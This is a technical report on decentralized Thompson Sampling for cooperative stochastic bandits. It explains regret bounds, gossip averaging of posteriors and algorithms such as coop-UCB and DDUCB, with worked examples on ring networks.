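# Decentralized Thompson Sampling on Communication Networks: When Cooperation Beats Learning Alone

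## What problem do the agents share, and what counts as beating isolated learning?

Decentralized Thompson Sampling is a family of methods by which several agents learn together which option gives the highest reward. Each agent tries the options for itself and can exchange messages only with its neighbours on a network. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of machines in a large computing system that must each quickly pick the best-performing hardware configuration. Lalitha and Goldsmith (2020), who extended Thompson Sampling to such networks in *Bayesian Algorithms for Decentralized Stochastic Bandits*, give as examples recommendation systems without a central server and sensor networks that plan traffic routes. An agent could also ignore its neighbours and learn alone, so cooperation is worthwhile only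 if the agents lose less reward while learning than they would in isolation.

### The bandit problem and regret

The learning problem is the stochastic multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, an agent pulls one of K arms, which represent its options. Arm k gives a random reward from a fixed distribution with mean μ_k. The agent does not know the means and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several levers. They considered clinical trials a more worthwhile application, with treatments as the arms and successive patients as the rounds. If the agent always pulls the arm with the best record so far, it may never discover that another arm is better, but if it keeps experimenting, it loses reward on inferior arms.

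Number the arms so that arm 1 has the highest mean, and write Δ_k = μ_1 − μ_k for the gap of arm k. Regret is the expected reward that the agent loses by not pulling arm 1 in every round. If n_k(T) stands for the number of times the agent pulls arm k in T rounds, then

R(T) = T·μ_1 − E[total reward] = Σ_k Δ_k · E[n_k(T)].

The right-hand form matters for the rest of the report. It counts pulls of inferior arms and weights each pull by that arm's gap, so an unlucky reward from the best arm adds no regret. If an agent always picked arms at random, its regret would grow in proportion to T, whereas good algorithms keep the growth logarithmic in T.

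### Thompson Sampling by hand

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades, although several people rediscovered it independently. The agent keeps a posterior for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's unknown mean reward given the data so far. In each round it draws one random number from each posterior, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's posterior with the reward. The probability that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, given its current data, that the arm is the best.

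With Bernoulli rewards, which are 1 with probability μ_k and 0 otherwise, the agent only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. It starts each arm at Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After S successes and F failures, the posterior is Beta(S+1, F+1), which has mean (S+1)/(S+F+2) and narrows as the counts grow. Here is a short run with two arms that have true means of 0.5 and 0.1, which the agent does not know. The draws and rewards are made up.

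| Round | Posterior, arm 1 | Posterior, arm 2 | Chance of pulling arm 1 | Draws (arm 1, arm 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 0.62, 0.35 | arm 1 pays 1 |
| 2 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,1) | 2/3 | 0.48, 0.71 | arm 2 pays 0 |
| 3 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,2) | 5/6 | 0.80, 0.22 | arm 1 pays 0 |
| 4 | Beta(2,2) | Beta(1,2) | 7/10 | 0.41, 0.37 | arm 1 pays 1 |
| 5 | Beta(3,2) | Beta(1,2) | 4/5 | | |

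In round 2 the agent pulls arm 2, although arm 1 has the better record, because a flat posterior often produces a high draw. This is the only pull in the run that adds regret, 0.4. Arm 1's failure in round 3 adds none, but it makes the agent less confident in arm 1 for a while.

A greedy agent, which pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean, can get stuck on a bad arm. Russo and colleagues describe three arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm pays out twice at the start, a greedy agent keeps pulling it, because that arm's estimate settles near 0.7 while the estimates for the untried arms remain at 0.5. Thompson Sampling avoids this by exploring arms whose means are uncertain. In another of their examples, an agent has seen 600 successes in 1,000 pulls of one arm, 400 in 1,000 of a second, and 2 in 5 of a third. Thompson Sampling then picks the three arms with probabilities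 of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It still tries the third arm because five pulls leave its mean uncertain, whereas 1,000 pulls of the second make it very unlikely that the second is best.

The width of the posterior determines how much an agent explores. Cooperation is attractive because another agent's observations of the same arm would narrow that posterior exactly as the agent's own do.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

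Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T, and they found the constant in front. For Bernoulli arms their result is that

R(T) / ln T is at least Σ_k Δ_k / d(μ_k, μ_1) in the limit of large T,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and

d(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q))

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a coin with bias p and one with bias q. It measures how much evidence an average pull yields that the coin has bias p and not q. An arm with mean 0.1 gives itself away quickly next to a best arm with mean 0.5: d is 0.368, and at T = 10,000 about ln T / d = 25 pulls are enough. For an arm with mean 0.45, d is only 0.005, and the same formula gives about 1,840 pulls. Each of those costs just 0.05, but together they cost some 92 units of reward, against 10 for the arm that is plainly bad.

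The bound holds for any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the arms' means. Without this condition the bound would be false, because an agent that always pulls arm 3 has no regret when arm 3 is the best.

For an inferior arm k, the proof compares the real world with an imagined one that is identical except that arm k is slightly better than arm 1. In the imagined world, a rule that meets the condition must pull arm k almost all the time, so it has only a tiny probability, of order T^(a−1) for some small a, of pulling that arm fewer than about ln T / d times. With so few pulls, the two worlds are hard to tell apart from the data, and what the agent sees is at most about T^(1−a) times likelier in the real world than in the imagined one. Multiplying the two figures cancels the powers of T and leaves a probability that still shrinks to zero. The agent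 in the real world must therefore almost surely pull arm k at least ln T / d times, and each pull adds Δ_k to its regret. The argument depends on how much data about arm k exists, regardless of who collected it.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson Sampling reaches this limit for Bernoulli rewards, a question open since 1933. For every ε > 0, they bound its regret by (1+ε) times the Lai–Robbins sum times (ln T + ln ln T), plus a constant that depends on ε and the means. As T grows, the constant and the ln ln T term become negligible relative to ln T, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same leading term by a different proof, which also shows that regret is at most of order √(KT ln T), whatever the gaps.

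An isolated agent running Thompson Sampling is a strong baseline for any cooperative scheme, because no other single-agent algorithm that meets the Lai–Robbins condition can improve on the leading term of its regret.

### Putting the agents on a network

N agents communicate over a graph whose edges show which agents can exchange messages. Lalitha and Goldsmith use the same model as *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits* (Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2018). Every agent faces the same K arms with the same means. In each round, all agents pull an arm at once, and each receives its own reward, independent of the others' rewards even if they pulled the same arm. Each agent then sends a message to its neighbours, which can use it from the next round on. The graph is undirected and connected, so information can eventually reach every agent, travelling one hop per round.

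The papers differ in what a message may contain. Lalitha and Goldsmith limit each message to a number of values polynomial in K, and their agents use gossip averaging to combine their posteriors with their neighbours'. In the main algorithm that Barnea and colleagues analyse, agents forward every raw observation they receive, and messages grow with the number of agents.

Agents that choose the same arm do not interfere with one another, so all N could pull arm 1 in every round, which would be ideal for each. One agent's choices affect another only through the information they produce. Two problems with similar names differ in this respect. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) reviews multiplayer bandits, in which agents that pull the same arm at the same time collide and lose reward. *Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse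 Hypergraphs* (Jin, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) analyses multi-agent Thompson Sampling in a setting where rewards depend on the arms that groups of agents choose jointly.

### Whose regret?

With many agents, regret can be measured in more than one way. Group regret, which Martínez-Rubio and colleagues bound, is the total regret of all N agents. Per-agent regret, which Lalitha and Goldsmith use, is group regret divided by N. Individual regret is the regret of one particular agent. A bound on every agent's individual regret also bounds the per-agent regret, but a bound on per-agent regret may not hold for every agent. Barnea and colleagues say the individual guarantee is much harder to obtain.

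The difference matters in practice because a low average can hide an agent that incurs most of the regret. Boursier and Perchet describe a scheme by Wang and colleagues in which the agents elect a leader that does all the exploring and tells the rest which arm looks best. Such a network may do very well on average, even though the leader gains little over learning alone.

### The two benchmarks and the ceiling on the gain

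In isolated learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own rewards and sends nothing to the others. If that algorithm is Thompson Sampling, its regret has the leading term C·ln T, where C is the Lai–Robbins sum Σ_k Δ_k / d(μ_k, μ_1). Per-agent and individual regret are equal in this setting, and group regret is N times as large.

The centralized benchmark, at the other extreme, is a hypothetical learner that observes every agent's rewards. Lalitha and Goldsmith model it as a network in which every agent broadcasts its arm and reward to all the others after each round. After T rounds, each agent has as much data as a single learner would have after NT pulls.

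No cooperative scheme can do noticeably better than this, because a single learner with NT pulls could simulate N agents following any scheme on any graph. It would play all their first-round choices one after another, then all their second-round choices, and so on, making each agent's choice using only the information that had reached that agent. Its regret would equal the group regret of the network. The group regret therefore obeys the Lai–Robbins bound for NT pulls, with leading term C·ln(NT), so the average regret per agent is at least C·ln(NT)/N to leading order.

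Divide the isolated figure by this one and the largest possible gain comes out as

N · ln T / ln(NT).

For more than one agent this is always less than N, and it approaches N as T grows with N fixed. Pooling can thus cut the average agent's regret by a factor of about N at most, because the agents still have to collect the same evidence about each inferior arm and can only split the work. This limit applies to the average, so a single agent that leaves the exploring to others can gain more than a factor of N, at their expense.

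The ceiling also doesn't prevent comparison with a weak baseline. Agrawal and Goyal restate the standard regret bound for UCB1, a popular algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean. The bound's leading term, 8·Σ_k ln T / Δ_k, is often many times the Lai–Robbins value. If a cooperative scheme shows a large gain over isolated agents using UCB1, that gain might shrink or vanish against isolated agents using Thompson Sampling.

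### Seventeen arms and 64 agents

For example, Lalitha and Goldsmith simulate N = 64 agents and 17 Bernoulli arms, one with mean 0.5 and sixteen with mean 0.1. Let the horizon be T = 10,000.

Each inferior arm has a gap of 0.4 and a divergence d(0.1, 0.5) of 0.368, so it contributes 0.4 / 0.368 = 1.087 to the Lai–Robbins sum. With sixteen such arms, C is about 17.4. The leading term of an isolated agent's regret is then 17.4 × ln 10,000, or about 160. In the centralized benchmark, the 64 agents make 640,000 pulls in total, so the leading term of their group regret is 17.4 × ln 640,000, which is about 232, or 3.6 per agent.

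| Leading terms, T = 10,000 | Isolated learning | Centralized benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls that inform each agent | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| Pulls needed of each inferior arm | 25 by every agent | 36 by all agents together |
| Rounds an agent spends on inferior arms | 400 | 9 |
| Per-agent regret | 160 | 3.6 |
| Group regret | 10,250 | 232 |

An agent that chose arms at random would lose about 3,765. Isolated Thompson Sampling already avoids about 96% of that loss, so cooperation can only reduce the remaining 4%. The gain from pooling is a factor of 44 here, not 64, because ln 640,000 is larger than ln 10,000. Lalitha and Goldsmith state the limit with ln T, where the calculation above uses ln(NT). The two agree as T goes to infinity, but at T = 10,000 their form would give 2.5 instead of 3.6.

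An average can hide large differences between agents. In the same instance, a group regret of 232 could mean that all 64 agents lose about 3.6 each, or it could mean that one agent loses 160, as if it had learned alone, while the other 63 lose little more than 1 each.

All these figures are asymptotic leading terms, and 10,000 rounds is not a long horizon for them. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) shows that regret at first grows linearly, not logarithmically, and that the asymptotic bound cannot be reached unless T is extremely large. The next term in the expansion is negative and of order ln(ln T), so a good algorithm may well have lower regret than the leading term. Kaufmann and colleagues saw this in simulations with ten arms and 20,000 rounds, where the mean regret of the best algorithms sometimes fell below the Lai–Robbins line. The figures 160 and 3.6 are best read as a guide to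 how much there is to gain, not as predictions of simulation results.

The centralized figure is the less reliable of the two. In the first round no agent has any data, so each picks an inferior arm with probability 16/17. That round alone adds 0.38 to each agent's expected regret, about a tenth of the 3.6. Real networks also need time to pass messages on. With full pooling, an agent spends about nine rounds on inferior arms over the whole run, but if the 64 agents are connected in a ring, data from the far side takes 32 rounds to arrive.

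## How does an agent run Thompson Sampling when it hears only from its neighbours?

With Bernoulli rewards, the centralized benchmark needs only each arm's successes and failures, summed over the whole network. On a graph, no agent sees those sums, so each must estimate them from its neighbours' messages without counting the same reward repeatedly. Adding neighbours' totals directly overcounts rewards. If agent 1 has one success, agent 2 has none, and each adds the other's total to its own after every round, both hold one success, then two, then four, although neither agent has pulled the arm again.

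### Gossip averaging

Averaging avoids this. Let agent i hold a number x_i and collect a new number y_i in each round. Under gossip averaging, also called running consensus, the agent adds the new number to the old one, sends the result to its neighbours, and then replaces its own number by a weighted average of what it holds and what it has received:

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij · (x_j + y_j).

The communication matrix W contains the weights, and W_ij is zero unless j is a neighbour of i or i itself. Each column of W sums to one, so averaging doesn't change the network's total. Each row also sums to one, so agents who agree stay in agreement. After m rounds of averaging, agent i holds a fraction (W^m)_ij of any number that started with agent j. With suitable weights, this fraction tends to 1/N for every pair of agents, and its distance from 1/N shrinks at least as fast as λ_2^m, so a large spectral gap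 1 − λ_2 means fast mixing.

Agents can build such a matrix with little knowledge of the graph. In one common method, each agent gives every neighbour's number the weight κ/d_max and its own number the remaining weight. Here d_max is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, and κ is a step size of at most 1. On a ring, where every agent has two neighbours, κ = 2/3 gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour's number and 1/3 to the agent's own.

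### Confidence bounds from averaged counts

Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, applied gossip averaging to this problem in an algorithm they call coop-UCB. Each agent runs two averages per arm, one of the total reward the arm has paid and one of the number of pulls. Both settle near the network's total divided by N. Their ratio estimates the arm's mean, because the division by N cancels. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest sum of this estimate and a bonus for uncertainty:

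bonus = σ · √( 2γ · ln t / (N·n_i) · (1 + ε_i / n_i) ).

Here n_i is agent i's averaged pull count for the arm, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and γ > 1 sets how much the agent explores. Without ε_i, this would be the usual UCB bonus for an agent that has seen N·n_i pulls. ε_i widens the bonus because the averages have not mixed evenly, so the estimate is noisier than one from N·n_i independent pulls.

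An agent can compute ε_i only if it knows the whole network, because ε_i depends on all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W. Badly placed agents also have a large ε_i, so they must explore more while better-placed agents exploit what those agents find.

Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2016), in *Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, removed the need for a map of the network. Their coop-UCB2 replaces ε_i with a function f(t) that is shared by all agents and grows more slowly than ln t, so an agent needs to know only N. f(t) eventually exceeds every ε_i, and from then on the bonus is wide enough. For large T, the bound on the group's pulls of an inferior arm is 4γ times the minimum that any centralized learner needs with Gaussian rewards.

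The function f(t) can take a very long time to reach ε_i. In the simulations, f(t) is √(ln t), and the worst-placed agent on one four-agent network has ε_i = 5.43, so f(t) doesn't reach ε_i until t = exp(5.43²), or about six trillion rounds. Until then, the proof gives almost no control over that agent's mistakes. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic and doesn't describe runs of practical length, even if the algorithm does well in simulation.

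The early proofs also had a gap. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues pointed out that coop-UCB's analysis used a concentration inequality that treats the number of pulls as fixed in advance, although that number depends on the rewards seen so far. They showed that a wider bonus gives a very similar bound. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2020), in *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, later proved an inequality that allows for this dependence, and extended coop-UCB2 from Gaussian rewards to all sub-Gaussian rewards, including all bounded ones.

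The 2016 paper also contains a related Bayesian algorithm, coop-UCL. Each agent puts the same averaged totals and counts into the standard Gaussian posterior formula, as if it had seen N·n_i rewards itself. It then pulls the arm with the highest upper credible limit, a value that the arm's mean exceeds only with a small probability under the posterior. The prior can include correlations between arms, so that a good reward from one arm raises the agent's estimate of a similar one. Coop-UCL is not Thompson Sampling, because it does not sample from its posteriors, but its agents do reach nearly the same posterior without exchanging raw data.

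### DDUCB: waiting until the data has mixed

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues attributed the problem to the most recent rewards. A reward that entered the average a hundred rounds ago may be spread almost evenly across the network, while one from the last round has reached only the agent that earned it and that agent's neighbours. Their algorithm, Decentralized Delayed UCB (DDUCB), leaves new rewards out of its decisions until they have mixed across the network.

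It works in stages of C rounds. Each agent keeps three sets of totals and counts: mixed numbers, on which it bases its choices, numbers that are still mixing, and numbers collected in the current stage. At the end of a stage, the agent adds the second set to the first, starts mixing the third, and opens a new one. The data behind a choice is at most 2C − 1 rounds old. The stage length is

C = ⌈ ln(2N/ε) / √(2·ln(1/λ_2)) ⌉,

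where ε sets the precision, with 1/22 as the recommended value. The square root comes from Chebyshev acceleration, in which an agent combines its last two averages with carefully chosen coefficients instead of averaging afresh each time. On a ring of 100 agents with weights of 1/3, λ_2 is 0.9987 and C is 164. Plain averaging would need about 5,850 rounds to guarantee the same precision.

To set C, an agent must know N and a lower bound on the spectral gap. In return, the theorem has a simple form. With the recommended parameters, the group regret satisfies

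R(T) < Σ_k 34.9·σ²·ln(NT) / Δ_k + (N·(6C + 1) + 4) · Σ_k Δ_k,

where σ² bounds the spread of the rewards and is 1/4 for Bernoulli arms, and the first sum runs over the inferior arms. The first term has the form of the regret of a centralized UCB learner and does not depend on the graph. The second is the price of the delay, and it does not grow with T. In coop-UCB's bound, by contrast, the graph multiplies the logarithm itself. On a ring, that multiplier grows in proportion to N², and DDUCB's stays constant.

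The bound's constants can be large, though. In the earlier example of 64 agents and 17 arms at T = 10,000, the first term is about 4,670. That is less than half the leading term for 64 isolated agents running Thompson Sampling (10,250) but 20 times the centralized figure of 232. If the agents form a ring with weights of 1/3, C is 100 and the second term is about 246,000, which is more than the 241,000 the group would lose by choosing arms at random. On this ring, ln T would have to exceed 320 before the bound fell below the leading term of isolated Thompson Sampling. The theorem establishes how regret grows with T, but on a badly connected graph like this one it doesn't show that cooperation reduces regret at any realistic T.

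### Averaging posteriors instead of counts

All these algorithms average statistics and then compute an upper limit from them. Lalitha and Goldsmith average the posteriors themselves, which lets any Bayesian rule take over from there. They combine the method with Thompson Sampling and also with Bayes-UCB, which picks the arm with the highest posterior quantile, much as coop-UCL does. In the Thompson Sampling version, every agent does the following in every round:

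1. It draws from its posteriors and pulls an arm exactly as an isolated agent would.
2. It updates the posterior of the arm it pulled, but raises the likelihood of the reward to a power η. If q(θ) is the old posterior density and f(r | θ) the probability of reward r when the arm's mean is θ, the updated posterior b(θ) is proportional to q(θ) · f(r | θ)^η.
3. It sends its posteriors for all K arms to its neighbours.
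4. It merges what it holds with what it receives by averaging logarithms with the weights in W. For each arm, ln q_i(θ) becomes Σ_j W_ij · ln b_j(θ), plus a constant that makes the density integrate to one.

The fourth step is the posterior merge. It looks abstract, but for common reward models it reduces to gossip averaging of a few parameters. The logarithm of a Beta(α, β) density is (α − 1)·ln θ + (β − 1)·ln(1 − θ) plus a constant. A weighted average of such expressions has the same form, so merging Beta posteriors gives a Beta posterior whose parameters are the weighted averages of the old ones. Let a_j be 1 if agent j pulled the arm in this round and 0 otherwise, and let r_j be its reward. Steps 2 to 4 then amount to

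α_i ← Σ_j W_ij · (α_j + η·a_j·r_j),
β_i ← Σ_j W_ij · (β_j + η·a_j·(1 − r_j)).

For Gaussian rewards with known variance σ², the posterior is also Gaussian. Its logarithm depends on the precision p, which is one divided by the posterior variance, and on the product of p and the posterior mean m. The merge averages these two:

p_i ← Σ_j W_ij · (p_j + η·a_j/σ²),
m_i ← (1/p_i) · Σ_j W_ij · (p_j·m_j + η·a_j·r_j/σ²),

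with the new p_i in the second line. An agent thus sends two numbers per arm in each round, however large the network is and however long it has been running.

Averaging the parameters leaves a shared prior, such as Beta(1,1), unchanged. Multiplying the neighbours' posteriors instead would count the prior once for every neighbour and count old rewards again in every round.

### Why the power is N

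Lalitha and Goldsmith raise the likelihood to the power η = N, which has the same effect as seeing each reward N times. With N = 4, a single success adds 4 to α. Without averaging, this would make the agent far too confident. Averaging eventually spreads those N counts evenly over the N agents, so each agent counts the reward exactly once.

With η = 1, each agent would estimate an arm's mean from the whole network's data, but its posterior would be as wide as if it had seen only the average agent's pulls. The agents would therefore keep pulling inferior arms about as often as they do in isolation.

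To set the power, an agent needs to know N, as in coop-UCB2 and coop-UCL, but not the spectral gap. If the agents think the network is half its true size, the posteriors stay too wide and the group pulls each inferior arm about twice as often as necessary. If they think it is twice its true size, they stop exploring after about half the pulls that the Lai–Robbins argument requires. No rule can do that and still meet the Lai–Robbins condition, so for some arms an overestimate must eventually add far more regret than it saves. Agents that have to estimate N should therefore prefer a low estimate.

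### One success on a ring of four

Suppose four agents sit on a ring in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. All start at Beta(1,1) for some arm, and η is 4. Agent 1 pulls the arm and succeeds, so its α rises from 1 to 5. If nobody pulls the arm again, α changes as follows, while β stays at 1 for every agent.

| Merges | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
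|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 7/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| many | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 3 learns nothing from the first merge because it is two hops from agent 1, on the opposite side of the ring. The four values always add up to 8, and the largest deviation from 2 shrinks by a factor of three with every merge, since λ_2 is 1/3 on this ring. In the limit, all four agents hold Beta(2,1), the posterior a centralized learner has after one success.

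A real run contains many pulls at once, but the update is linear in the parameters, so each reward spreads in this way independently of the others. The agents' parameters are the sum of these contributions.

### Early overcounting

In the row after the first merge, agents 1, 2 and 4 each hold α = 7/3, as if they had seen one and a third successes, when the network has seen only one. This excess is trivial on a ring of four but not on a large sparse network.

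Lalitha and Goldsmith write each agent's posterior in terms of powers of W, so after m merges, a reward that agent j collected counts N·(W^m)_ij times in agent i's posterior. Each reward should count once, but after the first merge it counts N·W_ii times for the agent that collected it. On a ring of 100 agents with weights of 1/3, that is about 33 observations. The derivation below uses the update rule to trace one reward around that ring.

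| Merges | Times the reward counts at its source | Times it counts 50 hops away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The posterior is therefore too narrow near a fresh reward and does not reflect that reward far away. Suppose the best arm has mean 0.5, an agent pulls it once in the first round, and it fails. If neither neighbour pulled that arm, the agent's posterior after the merge is Beta(1, 34.3), and a draw from it exceeds 0.1 with a probability of only 3%. If the failure were counted once, the posterior would be Beta(1, 2) and the probability would be 81%. One unlucky pull can thus make an agent almost stop pulling the best arm. Unlike an overconfident agent learning alone, this one also receives results from distant agents, which keep trying the arm because the failure has not reached their posteriors.

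The total amount of evidence is right even at this stage, because the rows of W sum to one and so each round's rewards always carry a total weight of N in each agent's posteriors. But the agent puts all of that weight on the few rewards that have reached it. If all 100 agents pulled the same arm in the first round, each would have received only three rewards but would hold a posterior as narrow as 100 would justify. Its standard deviation would be too small by a factor of about √(100/3), or nearly six.

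Better weights cannot fix this on a sparse graph. An agent with d neighbours can spread its reward over at most d + 1 agents in one merge, so at least one of them must count it N/(d + 1) times or more. On the ring of 100, that minimum is 33.3, which the equal weights already achieve. Each reward can count exactly once from the start only if every agent is linked to all the others.

How long the distortion lasts depends on the spectral gap. It lasts a few rounds on the ring of four, but on the ring of 100 a reward needs about 3,000 merges to count nearly equally at every agent, which is a large part of a 10,000-round run. The error still stays bounded. For Beta posteriors that start at Beta(1,1), α_i + β_i − 2 is exactly N times the averaged pull count that coop-UCB2 uses. Landgren and colleagues proved that this average differs from the true network count per agent by at most a constant that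 depends on the graph but not on T. The constant is 3 on the ring of four, so an agent's total for an arm is never off by more than 12 pulls, while the number of pulls of the best arm grows without limit.

Seen from this angle, the algorithms are different answers to the question of what to do with a reward that has not finished spreading.

| Algorithm | What the agents average | What each agent must know about the network | Treatment of fresh rewards |
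|---|---|---|---|
| coop-UCB | Reward totals and pull counts | N and its own ε_i, which depends on the whole graph | Widens the bonus by ε_i |
| coop-UCB2 | Reward totals and pull counts | N | Widens the bonus by f(t) |
| coop-UCL | Reward totals and pull counts, from which it builds a posterior | N | Widens the credible limit by f(t) |
| DDUCB | Reward totals and pull counts, in stages | N and a lower bound on the spectral gap | Holds them back until they have mixed |
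| Decentralized Thompson Sampling | Logarithms of posteriors | N | Uses them at once, without correction |

Lalitha and Goldsmith's choice has an advantage on the ring of 100, where a DDUCB agent may act on data up to 327 rounds old. It is also the only one of the five that does not include a term in the algorithm for the error of the averages. Lalitha and Goldsmith handle that error in their analysis by bounding the distance between an agent's posterior and the centralized one. Their regret bound for Bernoulli rewards matches the Lai–Robbins limit as T grows, but this asymptotic result does not rule out losses from overconfidence in the first few thousand rounds.

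In a variant of DDUCB that Martínez-Rubio and colleagues recommend, each agent adds its own new rewards, divided by N, to its mixed totals immediately instead of waiting for the stage to end. The agent later multiplies by N, so each new reward counts exactly once. When the stage ends, the newly mixed totals replace these provisional entries. A Thompson Sampling agent could do the same by keeping one set of parameters for mixing and another for drawing samples, though this requires more bookkeeping and its neighbours' data arrives with a delay.

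### Posteriors with no closed form

The Beta and Gaussian formulas work because an update keeps the posterior within the same family, so a few parameters describe it. Many reward distributions have no such family. For instance, if an arm's rewards come from several overlapping sources, the exact posterior becomes more complicated with every observation, so an agent can't store or send it.

In the 2021 journal version, Lalitha and Goldsmith combine their algorithm with variational inference for these cases. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, with closeness usually measured by KL divergence. *Variational inference for the multi-armed contextual bandit* (2017) had already applied it to a single Thompson Sampling agent, using mixture models that can approximate any continuous reward distribution if they have enough components. In the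 abstract of a talk on the network version, Lalitha gives Gaussian mixtures as an example of the simpler family.

The merge is harder here than in the Beta case. Averaging the logarithms of two Gaussian densities gives another Gaussian, but averaging the logarithms of two Gaussian mixtures does not in general give a mixture, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. An agent that wants to keep its messages short must therefore approximate twice, once in its own update and again after the merge. In Thompson Sampling, an approximate posterior that stays even modestly too narrow can stop an agent from exploring the best arm, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

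## What has been proved about the regret of averaged posteriors?

An agent that averages posteriors acts on rewards before they have spread through the network, so at first it is too confident given how little it has heard. A useful regret bound has to show that this early overconfidence adds only limited regret. Lalitha and Goldsmith proved such a bound for Bernoulli rewards. The bound is the best possible as the horizon T goes to infinity, but for runs of realistic length it does not show that cooperating agents have lower regret than isolated ones.

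### The theorem

The theorem assumes that all agents start every arm at Beta(1,1), raise the likelihood to the power N, and use a communication matrix W whose rows and columns sum to one. For every ε > 0, the per-agent regret after T rounds is then at most

Σ_k Δ_k · (1+ε)² · ln(NT) / (N · d(μ_k, μ_1))
+ 3 · (1 + 8/ε) · ln N / (1 − λ_2) · Σ_k Δ_k
+ O(1/ε^Ñ),

where Ñ is of order N · ln N / (1 − λ_2).

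The top line, the centralized term, is (1+ε)² times the leading term of the centralized benchmark. The middle line, the network term, is the regret added by slow communication, which grows as the spectral gap shrinks but does not depend on T. The last line, the remainder, does not depend on T either, and the O-notation does not give its size.

ε appears only in the analysis, not in the agents' algorithm, so anyone applying the theorem can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. A small ε brings the centralized term close to its ideal value but makes the other terms larger.

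### Sorting the bad pulls

The proof follows Agrawal and Goyal's 2012 analysis of a single agent. For each inferior arm k, it places two thresholds, x_k and y_k, between the arm's mean and the best mean, so that μ_k < x_k < y_k < μ_1. With ε = 1, an arm with mean 0.1 has thresholds of about 0.21 and 0.41 when the best mean is 0.5.

The proof divides the pulls of an inferior arm k into three cases and bounds the expected number of pulls in each. In the first case, a misjudged arm, the agent's estimate of the arm's mean (the share of successes among the counts in its posterior) is above x_k. In the second, a lucky draw, the estimate is at most x_k but the random draw is above y_k. In the third, neither is above its threshold, and the agent pulled arm k only because its draw for arm 1, the best arm, was also at most y_k. Pulls in this last case are due to the agent's posterior for arm 1.

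ε fixes the thresholds. The proof chooses x_k so that d(x_k, μ_1) is d(μ_k, μ_1) divided by 1+ε, and then y_k so that d(x_k, y_k) is smaller by the same factor again. As ε shrinks, x_k moves down towards μ_k and y_k moves up towards μ_1.

### The distance from the centralized posterior

For a single agent, the counts in the posterior are its own pulls. On a network, they are a weighted sum of all agents' pulls, and the proof has to bound how far that sum can be from the true total.

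After m merges, a pull by agent j counts N·(W^m)_ij times in agent i's posterior, where the centralized learner would count it once. Each agent pulls an arm at most once per round, so agent i's count for that arm differs from the true total by at most

N · Σ_m Σ_j |(W^m)_ij − 1/N|,

with m running over all the merges so far. For any one m, the inner sum is never more than 2, because both sets of weights add up to one. If W is symmetric, it is also at most √N · λ_2^m. The limit of 2 is the useful one for roughly the first ln N / (2(1 − λ_2)) merges. From then on the other limit shrinks geometrically and adds something of order 1/(1 − λ_2). The whole double sum is therefore of order ln N / (1 − λ_2), and multiplying by N gives Ñ. In their appendix Lalitha and Goldsmith define Ñ with an extra factor of 4.

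This bound, like the one Landgren and colleagues proved for averaged counts, does not grow with T, so the error becomes negligible for any arm the agents pull often.

The lemma is far from exact. On the ring of four agents from the previous section, with weights of 1/3, working out the double sum by hand shows that an agent's count is never off by more than 1.5 pulls, whereas the appendix formula gives Ñ = 33.

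### Where the three terms come from

Lucky draws produce the centralized term. If an agent's posterior for arm k holds n observations and the share of successes is at most x_k, a draw exceeds y_k with probability at most about e^(−n·d(x_k, y_k)). Once n reaches ln(NT)/d(x_k, y_k), that probability is at most about 1/(NT). The network draws from its posteriors for arm k only NT times, so from then on lucky draws cause at most about one more pull in total. Nearly all pulls caused by lucky draws therefore happen earlier, while the network's true total of pulls of arm k is below ln(NT)/d(x_k, y_k) + Ñ. Each pull raises that total by one, so the network can make at most about that many. Dividing by N turns ln(NT)/d(x_k, y_k) into the centralized term, and Ñ/N is of order ln N / (1 − λ_2), which is the part of the network term without ε.

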